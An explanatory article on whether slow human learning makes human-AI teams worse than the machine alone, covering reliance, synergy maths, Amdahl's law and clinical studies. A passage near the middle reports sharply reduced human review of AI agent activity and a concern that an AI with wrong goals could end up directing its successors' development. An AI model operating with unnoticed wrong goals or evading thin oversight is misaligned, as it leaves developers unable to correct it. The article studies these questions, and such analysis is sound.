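# Human learning speed in human-machine teams: when slow adaptation makes the team worse than the machine alone

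## What it means for a team to do worse than its machine

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that produce a joint result, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a chess move. People usually expect such a team to do better than either the person or the machine alone, because each can catch the other's mistakes. A contrary argument holds that people learn and adapt so slowly that they make the team do worse than the machine would alone. Some researchers use the word "team" only for closer partnerships. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* cites a definition by O'Neill and colleagues that requires people to regard the machine as a member with its own role. A doctor who glances at a program's output before signing a diagnosis would not meet that definition, but we can still compare how well she does with the program, how well she does without it, and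 how well the program does alone.

### A test with fake hotel reviews

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine ones from sites such as TripAdvisor or fakes written by paid online workers. Each participant judged 30 reviews, either unaided or with a machine's verdict on every review. The machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the machine 69%, according to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments).

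The verdicts did not come from a real AI. Cabrera and colleagues fixed them in advance so that every participant saw 22 right answers and 8 wrong ones, but told participants that the machine was 90% accurate. The machine was wrong on one of 20 ordinary reviews, three of five reviews with under 50 words, and four of five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. One group of participants also saw a warning next to each review of the last two types, giving the machine's accuracy on that type. The 69% figure almost certainly comes from this group. Cabrera and colleagues put its advantage over unaided people at between 6 and 22 percentage points. People who saw the verdicts without warnings did not do significantly better than people with no machine at all.

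Two definitions separate what went well here from what went badly. Write H for the score of the person alone, A for the machine alone and T for the team:

- *augmentation* means T > H: the team does better than the person alone;
- *synergy* means T > max(H, A): the team does better than the person alone and better than the machine alone.

In the reviews test, the team scored 69%, better than people alone (55%) but worse than the machine alone (73%), so there was augmentation without synergy. A participant who ignored the reviews and copied the machine every time would have beaten the average participant who read them. When the same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine alone 73% and the team 90%, which is synergy.

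Augmentation is much the easier of the two to achieve, because a person working with a better machine can improve simply by following its advice. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why anyone would involve the person at all in that case, legal and ethical reasons aside. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the earlier studies in which explanations helped the team had all used a machine more accurate than both the person and the team. Those studies could therefore report an improvement over the unaided person even though the machine alone would have done better.

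Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or points, so researchers convert the results to a common measure called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A value near 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative value for synergy means the team did worse than the better of its two members.

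### Reliance and mental models

*Reliance* is how far a person follows the machine's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. When a question has only two answers, as with the reviews, the team gains a right answer over the machine each time the person rejects a wrong verdict and loses one each time the person rejects a right verdict. The machine had 22 right answers out of 30 and the team ended with about 21, so participants on average rejected one or two more right verdicts than wrong ones.

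To choose better, a person needs a *mental model* of the machine, an idea of where to trust it and where it errs. For the reviews, a good model is simply to trust the machine except on very short reviews and those full of exclamation marks. The warnings gave participants this model. Someone who copied the machine's verdict on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the 10 flagged ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews.

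Participants fell far short of that. Cabrera and colleagues found that the warnings did not raise accuracy on the flagged reviews. They helped indirectly, because people who knew where the machine was weak followed it more often everywhere else. The researchers suspect that participants could not decide whether to overrule a verdict even when they knew it was probably wrong. This matters for the argument about slow learning because knowing a fact about the machine and acting on it seem to be separate steps.

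Users also have trouble forming mental models of AI systems. They cannot see how most of these systems reach an answer, and a slight change in the input can change the output for no reason a person would recognise. People also tend to expect a machine to fail where a human would, and that expectation is often wrong.

### Three kinds of slowness

"Humans are slow" can mean several things. *Reaction speed* is the time between a signal and a response, such as the time a driver takes to brake. The mathematician Norbert Wiener stressed this kind of slowness in a 1960 essay. *Working speed* is how fast a person gets through material. Participants in the reviews test took about 15 minutes for 30 reviews, or half a minute each. *Adaptation speed* is how many cases, or how much time, a person or machine needs to adjust to a new task, partner or situation.

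The claim that people hold their machines back through slow learning is about adaptation speed. Someone can read quickly and still need months to learn when a diagnostic program gives misleading results. Reaction speed and working speed matter when they limit how much experience a person can collect. A person can get through thirty hotel reviews in a quarter of an hour, but thirty cases that take an hour each fill most of a working week. A situation that unfolds faster than a person can respond may give that person no usable practice at all. Even a quick worker learns little about the machine if nobody says afterwards which answers were right. If a developer replaces the system, part of the person's mental model may become obsolete before it is finished.

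In the reviews test, the accuracy of the group that saw warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If that group averaged 69%, a straight line with this slope would run from about 60% on the first review to about 78% on the last, which is above the machine's 73%. This is weak evidence that the group overtook the machine, because the analysis was exploratory and covered about two dozen people. But it does mean that an average over a short session can be a poor measure of how well a team performs once the person has had some practice.

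### Complementarity and synergy

*Complementarity* is a difference in knowledge, skill or errors between person and machine that makes synergy possible, whether or not a team achieves it. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists possible sources of this difference: the person and machine may have access to different information, pursue different objectives, hold different models of the world or be able to produce different kinds of output.

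The bird photographs give a clear example of a team failing to use its complementary skills. The mock machine did badly on two species of woodpecker that unaided people could tell apart fairly well. When participants saw the machine's answers without a warning, they trusted them and did significantly worse on those birds than people who had no machine.

Much of the literature instead uses "complementarity" for the result. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the conditions under which the team outperforms people alone or AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property: a team has it on a given set of cases if its error is lower than either member's. Keeping "synergy" for the result makes it possible to say that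 two parties have different strengths but fail to benefit from them.

Economists mean something else again. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the others. For two inputs, each at a low or a high level, and a payoff f, the condition is

f(high, high) − f(low, high) ≥ f(high, low) − f(low, low).

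Two inputs are complements when raising one helps at least as much when the other is high as when it is low. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) applies this idea to AI labour. In its model, AI and human labour are complements when the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is below 1. More AI labour then makes human labour more productive.

Inputs can be complements in the economist's sense even when the team fails to reach synergy. Suppose that a clinic requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. With an old program, doctors are right 70% of the time, and a training course raises this to 72%. With a new program, they are right 78% of the time, and the same course raises this to 86%. The program and the training are complements because the better program increases the gain from training from 2 percentage points to 8. But if the new program alone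 is right 90% of the time, there is still no synergy. Economists test for complements by varying the amount of each input while both parties stay in the team, whereas testing for synergy requires comparing the team with one party working alone.

The same can be true of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that doctors treat only when their confidence in the diagnosis passes a threshold. The machine has laboratory results and historical records, the doctor has bedside observations, and neither is enough to reach the threshold alone. To someone who combines the two perfectly, each party's information is therefore worth more alongside the other's. But a doctor who overestimates how much the findings prove together may treat many healthy patients, and can do more harm than a machine that never recommends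 treatment.

### Ways of combining person and machine

In the most common arrangement, the machine advises and the person decides. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected worked roughly this way. The person may choose between their own answer and the machine's, or use the advice to reach a third answer, such as a price between the two estimates. In both cases, the team's performance depends on how the person relies on the machine, and so on how quickly the person can build a mental model of it.

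The machine can also hand some cases to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which a system learned to classify images and to estimate how a person would classify them. It classified an image itself when it was more confident than it predicted the person would be, and passed the rest to the person. The combination was right on 84% of the images, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the machine alone. The person never has to decide whether to believe the machine. The system has to do the learning instead, by finding out what the person is good at.

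People and machines can also take different parts of one task. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists looked at an analysis of a patient and gave the system feedback on particular features, and the system then produced the assessment. The assessment was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the system without their input. But dividing a task doesn't guarantee a better result. When Lai and colleagues had people edit machine-drafted summaries of online posts, the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, and the unedited drafts scored 4.7. People who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8, presumably because a mediocre draft was a worse start than a blank page.

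Finally, a formula can combine the separate judgements of person and machine. For numbers, it might be a weighted average. For yes-or-no questions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers rules such as diagnosing a disease only if both say yes, or if either does. Requiring both to say yes reduces false alarms and suits rare conditions, while accepting a yes from either suits common ones.

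In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A doctor and a machine each diagnose everyone, and each is right 80% of the time on both the ill and the healthy, with independent errors. Either alone would be right on 800 patients. If a diagnosis of illness requires both to say yes, they catch 64 of the ill and raise 36 false alarms, so they are right on 928 patients. If one yes is enough, they catch 96 of the ill but raise 324 false alarms, so they are right on only 672. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes synergy as well documented when independent judgements are combined statistically, but much less well understood when people interact with the machine's output. With a statistical rule, the person doesn't have to learn when to trust the machine, but someone still has to choose the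 right rule for the task.

### Speed and cost

The best arrangement depends on more than accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual yes-or-no definition of synergy ignores both the size of the gain and the effort, decision time, training and monitoring needed to achieve it. Under that definition, a team that makes one more correct decision per thousand than its machine has synergy, just as a team that halves the machine's errors does.

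In the bird test, Cabrera and colleagues paid $2 for 30 judgements, or about $6.70 per hundred. The team got 17 more birds right per hundred than the machine alone, so each extra right answer cost about 39 cents. That is worth paying only if a mistake costs more than 39 cents. In the reviews test, at the same rate of pay, the team got four fewer answers right per hundred than the machine alone. Human checking also takes time. At half a minute each, a million items would take one person over 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work, and answers that arrive after a deadline may be worth nothing. A system that refers one case in ten to a person needs a tenth of that labour, so its owner may prefer it to a slightly more accurate system where a person checks everything.

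Keeping the person can also be worthwhile when some errors cost far more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues give the examples of radiology and bail decisions, where a few rare errors may cause most of the harm. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, one costing $100,000 and the others $100 each. A person who prevents the $100,000 error but adds 30 $100 errors lowers accuracy from 98% to 95.1% and reduces the total cost of errors from $101,900 to $4,900.

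## The argument from human slowness and the replies to it

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people and machines work on different time scales that are hard to coordinate. People can criticise what a machine does, but if they cannot keep up with it, their criticism may come far too late to make a difference. One of his examples is a driver who sees a wall but cannot react in time to stop the car. Another is a bottle factory owner who learns too slowly. He programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production.

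Wiener was writing about control and did not ask whether a person and a machine together would score lower than the machine alone. He advised people to be quite sure of the purpose they give a machine, since there may be no time to correct it. He also thought the brain had an advantage that mattered more than accuracy or speed, its "capacity to modify itself into a new machine". He expected the brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

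Two months earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had used a similar contrast to argue for partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described people as flexible and able to reprogram themselves when they learn something new, and computers as fast and accurate but bound by their programs. He recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He argued that a computer could take over that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and handled situations too rare for anyone to have programmed. He conceded that machines might one day do most of the thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership would last between 10 and 500 years before then.

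### Three premises

The case against keeping the person goes like this:

1. The machine works faster than the person and also improves faster.
2. The joint process has to wait for the person, or it depends on the person having an up-to-date understanding of the machine.
3. What the person adds does not repay that cost.

The argument's conclusion is that the machine would do better alone, but "better" could mean two things. If only accuracy counts, a team that takes a day longer than its machine but reaches a better answer has still beaten it. The person then makes the result worse only through bad judgement, for example by overruling the machine because of a weakness that its developer fixed last month. If time counts as well, the team can lose to its machine by being slow, even when the person makes no mistakes.

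### Whether the machine improves faster

Few people would dispute that machines work faster than humans, but an AI system in use may not be learning anything. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that current AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) take in new text as they work but do not update their weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour, during a task. A new employee who hears twice that a client hates phone calls will probably remember it next month, while an agent may need a reminder every time.

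But machines also improve between tasks. Wiener already knew of checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Today developers frequently replace whole systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its AI research and development that its own model, Claude, "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A new version can reach every user at once, while each user has to find out separately what has changed. So the premise looks sound over months and across versions. Within a single job, whether it holds depends on measured learning rates, and the person may well adapt sooner.

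### Waiting for the person

The usual way to work out what a wait costs is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against building computers out of many processors that work side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence, and he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut this share to a third. However many processors shared the remaining work, he estimated, the housekeeping would limit the gain to five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula:

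speed-up = 1 / (s + p/N),

where s is the share of the time that goes on work nobody can speed up, p is the rest, and N is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 54 for the machine's part and 6 for a person's review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.54 minutes and the whole job takes 6.54. The job is then done 9.2 times as fast, and the review takes up 92% of the time. Even with an infinitely fast machine, the review would still take 6 minutes, so the job could be done at most 10 times as fast.

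| Speed of the machine's part | Whole job (minutes) | Gain over the original hour | Person's share of the time | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | – | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 | 5.3 times | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 6.54 | 9.2 times | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 6.05 | 9.9 times | 99% | 112 times |

The writer Gwern Branwen emphasizes the pattern in the last column in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where he argues against a safety proposal under which AI systems would only give advice and people would approve and carry out every action. Removing the person gains almost nothing when the machine is slow, but the gain grows as the machine gets faster, until it may be worth replacing the person even with a machine that is worse in other respects. His example is high-frequency trading, where programs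 buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the machine can at most double the system's speed, which would be a crippling limit against a competitor without an overseer. Branwen expects such competition to keep displacing people, though he allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down.

An old answer to the problem of waiting is to give the faster party something else to do. Licklider thought the computers of his day were too fast and too expensive to serve one user at a time, so he proposed that many users share each machine. The arrangement also works in reverse, with many AI agents sharing one person. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, removing that wait would let a session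 finish in about a fifth of the time. Total output might not rise fivefold, however, because the person may be instructing one agent while another waits.

Sharing does not help if a person has to check everything. At six minutes a review, one person can approve 10 jobs an hour, while the faster machine in the example could finish 111. The team can close this gap by making each review cover more work or by reviewing less of the work.

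### Bigger jobs and fewer checks

Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people use a computer with a thousand processors to run bigger problems, not the same small one. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had three programs in which the part that had to run in sequence took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula gives such programs speed-ups of between about 110 and 200 on 1,024 processors. They measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 when they let the problems grow with the machine while the sequential part stayed the same size.

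In the one-hour example, the person could keep the six-minute review and let the faster machine work for the other 54 minutes. The hour would produce 100 times as much as before, compared with a 9.2-times speedup for the fixed job. This assumes reviewing 100 times as much output still takes six minutes, which might be true of a single yes-or-no decision at the end but is hard to believe of a long document or a large program.

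Liang assumes the opposite, that human effort grows in step with the job. If the job consists of E decisions, the effort is

H = (ν + a + b + c) × E.

Here ν is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the machine cannot predict what the person wants. The symbols a, b and c stand for the effort per decision needed to check the output, correct it and split the job into parts. A better machine makes the terms in the bracket smaller, but a job twice as long still takes twice the human effort. Liang calls this "essentially bookkeeping", since the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions.

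Still, there is a good reason to expect something like it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, someone has to check the work at least every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, a check every 223 steps is enough. That is about a tenth as many checks, but the number still doubles whenever the job doubles in length.

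Liang also lists the conditions under which the result fails. If tests or formal proofs can check the output automatically, human checking need not grow with the job, although somebody still has to specify what is wanted. It would help more if the machine learned during the job. Suppose the chance that it needs the person's instructions is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Then a job of 1,000 decisions needs about 7 instructions, and a job of a million needs about 14. The person adds a negligible burden because the machine adapts to them quickly.

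Another option is to consult people only at critical points. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) recommends this in reply to the complaint that people are a bottleneck, though it concedes the complaint for some time-critical tasks. If a person reviews only one job in ten, the average time in the example falls from 6.54 minutes to 1.14, which is 53 times faster than the original hour. However, a person or program must still choose the right jobs for review.

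That ability to pick can matter more than the machine's overall accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who can accept the machine's answer or spend time solving the case, and finds that a less accurate machine can be the better partner. In a hypothetical example, a person has time to solve 20 of 100 cases and gets 19 of them right. The first machine is right on 90 cases, but there is no indication of where its errors are. The person takes 20 cases at random, the machine gets 72 of the other 80 right, and the total is 91. The second machine is right on only 85, but all 15 of its errors are among 20 cases that it marks as doubtful. The person takes those 20, and the total is 99.

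In practice, AI companies have greatly reduced human review. From Anthropic's published figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of these, or at most one in a million of all records. At that rate, the agents hardly wait for review, though they still wait for people to give them instructions. The companies seem to consider waiting a serious problem, but the checks they gave up may still have been worth having. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly leave an AI system with the wrong goals in charge of developing its successors.

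### Knight Capital

A process that no longer waits for people may still need someone who understands it. Branwen thinks the US stockbroker Knight Capital illustrates what happens when a firm cannot have many people involved in a fast process: when something goes wrong, the people there struggle to find the problem before the losses mount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

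In July 2012 Knight's staff began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server and nobody noticed. When trading began on 1 August, orders that reached this server set off a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Staff had since moved the code that signalled when an order was complete, without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

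Senior staff saw the positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt at a fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

The case supports Wiener's point that understanding can come too late, and also suggests that a hurried intervention may be worse than none. It gives little support to the view that the machine would do better alone. The software did not learn, and it was already trading without anyone approving its orders. People made the decisive mistakes over days and years, and slow human work could have prevented them. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting an hour and a half before the market opened. These emails were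 not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

Knight also had no automatic limit on its total exposure. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. If it had, a limit that people had time to consider in advance would have stopped the trading at machine speed, before anyone understood the cause. The design of a system therefore partly determines how much it depends on up-to-date human understanding. But limits set in advance are a poor substitute for that understanding when the harm does not show up in a number that someone thought to limit.

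### Large tasks and fast ones

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an autonomous AI system should be compared with a person who has equally advanced tools, rather than with an unaided person, as in much of the argument from human slowness. An autonomous system that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator.

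Grace grants that the autonomous system keeps some advantages. An equivalent tool may not exist, every part of the system's work can take account of the final goal, and its abilities fit together more smoothly. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator, and may buy cheaper groceries as a result. But anyone can get out a calculator for a big financial decision, and ten minutes of calculation adds about 0.2% to the time spent on a decision that takes two working weeks. So Grace expects the autonomous system's advantage to be small for large, important, one-off tasks. She concedes that it may be substantial in rapid interaction with people and in strategic situations that change quickly.

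Grace claims only that people with tools may not fall far behind the machine, not that they will beat it. Her reply works best for tasks that are large because of one important decision. A project can also be large because it has a thousand small steps, and if each step waits six minutes for approval, the waits add up to 100 hours. Grace suggested that, if she was right, tools used by people would do most of the work in large one-off tasks such as advanced science. Claude's growing role in leading Anthropic's research counts somewhat against that, though the evidence is one company's measure of its own work, and people there still set the broad direction.

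### Copying the machine

The remaining premise is that the person is not worth including. Licklider thought people would be valuable in very rare situations, because the probabilities of many rare events add up. If 100 independent kinds of trouble each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day, there is nearly a 10% chance of at least one. A person who handles these well and otherwise copies the machine can only improve on it. More generally, it seems that a team should never do worse than its machine, because the person can always copy it.

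*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) notes that experiments have clearly contradicted the parallel argument that people with advice should do at least as well as people without it, since they can ignore it. In the earlier studies that *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reviewed, every team scored below its machine, even though the people could have copied the machine's answers.

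Branwen makes a similar argument about machines. He says a system that can act can always choose merely to advise, so it can do at least as well as a system that only advises, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. People likewise need enough experience to learn when to copy, so the argument again depends on how quickly they adapt.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell the cases where the machine is better from those where the person is. If a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right on 70 of them and the person on 30, a judge who could always tell which was right would score 100. Someone who follows the machine on only half the cases can score at most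 80, so the reliance loss is 20. If they choose that half at random, they score 50 on average, and the other 30 points are discrimination loss. Always following the machine would score 70.

To do better than copying the machine, the person has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. In this example they start from 30%, so they have to learn a good deal about when their own judgement is better. They may not realise that they are below half. A doctor and a machine that look at the same X-ray may seem to offer two independent opinions, even though both rely on one image. Amin and colleagues analyse a person who overlooks this overlap. They find that when the overlap is high, the assisted person is never the best choice, and either the person or the machine should decide alone.

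A manager could avoid the problem by ordering staff to copy the machine every time. The team would then be exactly as accurate as the machine, but the person's review would still take time. In the example with the faster machine, six minutes of review make the job 12 times as long without changing the result.

### Dividing the work

Economists have another argument for keeping people, which holds even if they are not better than the machine at anything. The principle of comparative advantage says that each party should do the work at which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Suppose a machine can read 60 scans or interview 6 patients in an hour, a doctor can read 2 scans or interview 2 patients, and both do the work equally well. The clinic needs 20 interviews in a ten-hour day. If the machine does everything, the interviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes, leaving it time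 to read 400 scans. If the doctor does the interviews, the machine can read 600 scans, so the doctor adds 200 scans a day despite being slower at both tasks.

The gain depends on the machine's time being scarce. If the clinic can run a second copy of the machine for less than the doctor's pay, the copy can do the interviews instead. The gain also depends on the doctor and the machine working at the same time, so that neither waits for the other.

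Comparative advantage gives no such support for having the doctor check all the machine's work. Suppose the doctor can check 20 scans an hour, ten times as many as she could read unaided. She gets through 200 a day, and the machine has to do the interviews, so the clinic has half as many usable scans as the 400 the machine could have read alone. The checks have to improve accuracy enough to make up for the lost scans. If a correct reading is worth $1, a wrong one costs $5, and the machine is right 90% of the time, 400 unchecked scans are worth $160. If checking raises accuracy to 98%, 200 checked scans are worth $176, a gain of $16 that the doctor's salary might cancel. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the unchecked scans are worth $280, and 200 checked scans could not be worth more than $200 even if the doctor caught every error.

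## Mathematical results on when two judges beat the better one

At yes-or-no questions, simple counting shows when a team beats its machine. If the team keeps every answer on which the person and the machine agree, only their disagreements matter. Let C be the number of machine errors that the person corrects, and O the number of right machine answers that the person overrules. Then

team's right answers = machine's right answers + C − O.

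The team beats the machine only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they overrule right ones. Which answers the person overrules matters much more than how many. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a machine that is right two times in three and a person who overrules it one time in three. The team is always right if the person overrules only wrong answers, and right a third of the time if the person overrules only right ones.

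### How high the bar is

In an invented example, a person and a machine judge the same 1,000 cases. The person is right on 70% of them and the machine on 90%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the person is right 70% of the time whether the machine is right or wrong. Both are right on 630 cases and both are wrong on 30. They disagree on the other 340, where the machine is right 270 times and the person 70 times.

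The team starts with the 630 shared right answers and needs more than 900 to beat the machine. The person therefore has to settle more than 270 of the 340 disagreements (79.4%) correctly. Someone who flipped a coin at each disagreement would average 800 right answers, 100 fewer than the machine.

If the machine is right 98% of the time, the two disagree on 308 cases and the machine is right in 294 of them, so the bar rises to 95.5%. In general, with independent errors and with H and A as the shares that the person and the machine get right, the bar is

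A(1 − H) / [A(1 − H) + H(1 − A)].

| Machine alone | Both wrong | Disagreements | Machine right | Person right | Share the person must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 420 | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 340 | 270 | 70 | 79.4% |
| 98% | 6 | 308 | 294 | 14 | 95.5% |
| 90%, more shared errors | 80 | 240 | 220 | 20 | 91.7% |

A person who catches half of the 90% machine's 70 correctable errors can overrule up to 34 of its 270 right answers in the disagreements, about one in eight, and the team will still beat the machine alone. With the 98% machine, a person who catches 7 of the 14 correctable errors can overrule only 6 of the 294 right answers, or one in 49.

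The better machine also gives the person less to learn from. Only the person is right in about one case in 14 with the first machine and one in 71 with the second. If someone needs to see 30 such cases to work out what they have in common, they have to go through about 430 cases with the first machine and 2,100 with the second. At an hour each, 2,100 cases is about a year of full-time work, and somebody has to supply the correct answer to every one.

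Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a blurred scan is hard for both judges. The last row of the table keeps the accuracies at 70% and 90% but has both judges wrong on 80 cases instead of 30. That leaves only 20 machine errors for the person to correct. Even a person who settled every disagreement correctly would bring the team to only 920 correct answers, compared with 970 when errors are independent. The usual measure is the correlation between errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both judges fail on exactly the same cases. The 80 shared errors correspond to a correlation of 0.36. At 0.51, the person shares all 100 of the machine's errors, and no method of settling disagreements can make the team more accurate than the machine alone.

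The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence, and so can rarely if ever justify setting a valid formula aside. The person should also overrule in the 14 cases in the numerical example, but nothing as obvious as a broken leg distinguishes them from the 294 where the person is mistaken.

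### Eight patterns and seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues extend the counting to teams that sometimes reject an answer both members agreed on. They sort cases by whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right, which gives eight "reliance patterns". The last two columns of the table below show what each pattern adds to the team's score compared with each member alone.

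| Person first | Machine | Final | What happened | Against machine | Against person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Shared error stays | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | right | Shared error corrected | +1 | +1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Right machine answer overruled | −1 | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | Person accepts a correction | 0 | +1 |
| right | wrong | wrong | Machine misleads the person | 0 | −1 |
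| right | wrong | right | Machine error corrected | +1 | 0 |
| right | right | wrong | Shared right answer dropped | −1 | −1 |
| right | right | right | Shared right answer stays | 0 | 0 |

The team achieves synergy if and only if both columns have a positive total. If the team never changes an answer the person and machine agree on, this reduces to two conditions. The person must correct the machine's wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones ("Human Correction"), and must accept the machine's corrections more often than its advice misleads them ("Algorithmic Correction"). When the machine is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the machine also beats the person.

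Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's and then gave a final one.

| Task | Person | Machine | Team | Machine errors corrected | Right machine answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
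| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Only the last three teams achieved synergy. In the X-ray study, the doctors abandoned 16 right answers they had shared with the machine and corrected only 10 shared errors, but they handled disagreements so well that the team still beat its better member by 9 percentage points.

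In all four failures the machine was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the doctors overrode the machine too often. When the doctors had been wrong and the machine right, they rejected its answer 59 to 84% of the time, compared with 19% in the X-ray study and 23% in the colorectal one. When they had been right and the machine wrong, they kept their answer 85 to 91% of the time, which is more often than in the colitis and colorectal studies. Perhaps having to commit to a diagnosis first made it harder to give up.

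The colitis study shows how much the bar matters. It had about as many cases as the study of inflamed lesions, and its doctors overruled almost as many right machine answers, 345 compared with 350. But the colitis machine made more errors on cases that the doctors had got right, 635 compared with 397. The colitis doctors were misled by a larger share of these errors but still corrected 494, enough for synergy, while the doctors in the other study corrected 336.

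Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the two with a real one had the largest gains. With only seven studies that differ in many ways, the effect of the machine's accuracy is hard to separate from the effects of the other differences. But none of these teams beat a machine that was better than its doctors, which is the case that matters most for the argument from slow learning.

### Giving the machine a fixed weight

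People often form a general impression of how good a machine is and rely on it to that extent every time. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that this cannot produce synergy in a simple model. They divide cases into types, for example sharp and blurred images. On each type the person has an average error h, the machine has an average error a, and the team's error lies somewhere between them:

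team's error = (1 − w) × a + w × h,

where w is the weight on the person's judgement. If w is the same for every type, the team's overall error is the same mixture of the two overall errors, and a mixture cannot be smaller than both its ingredients. Synergy is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

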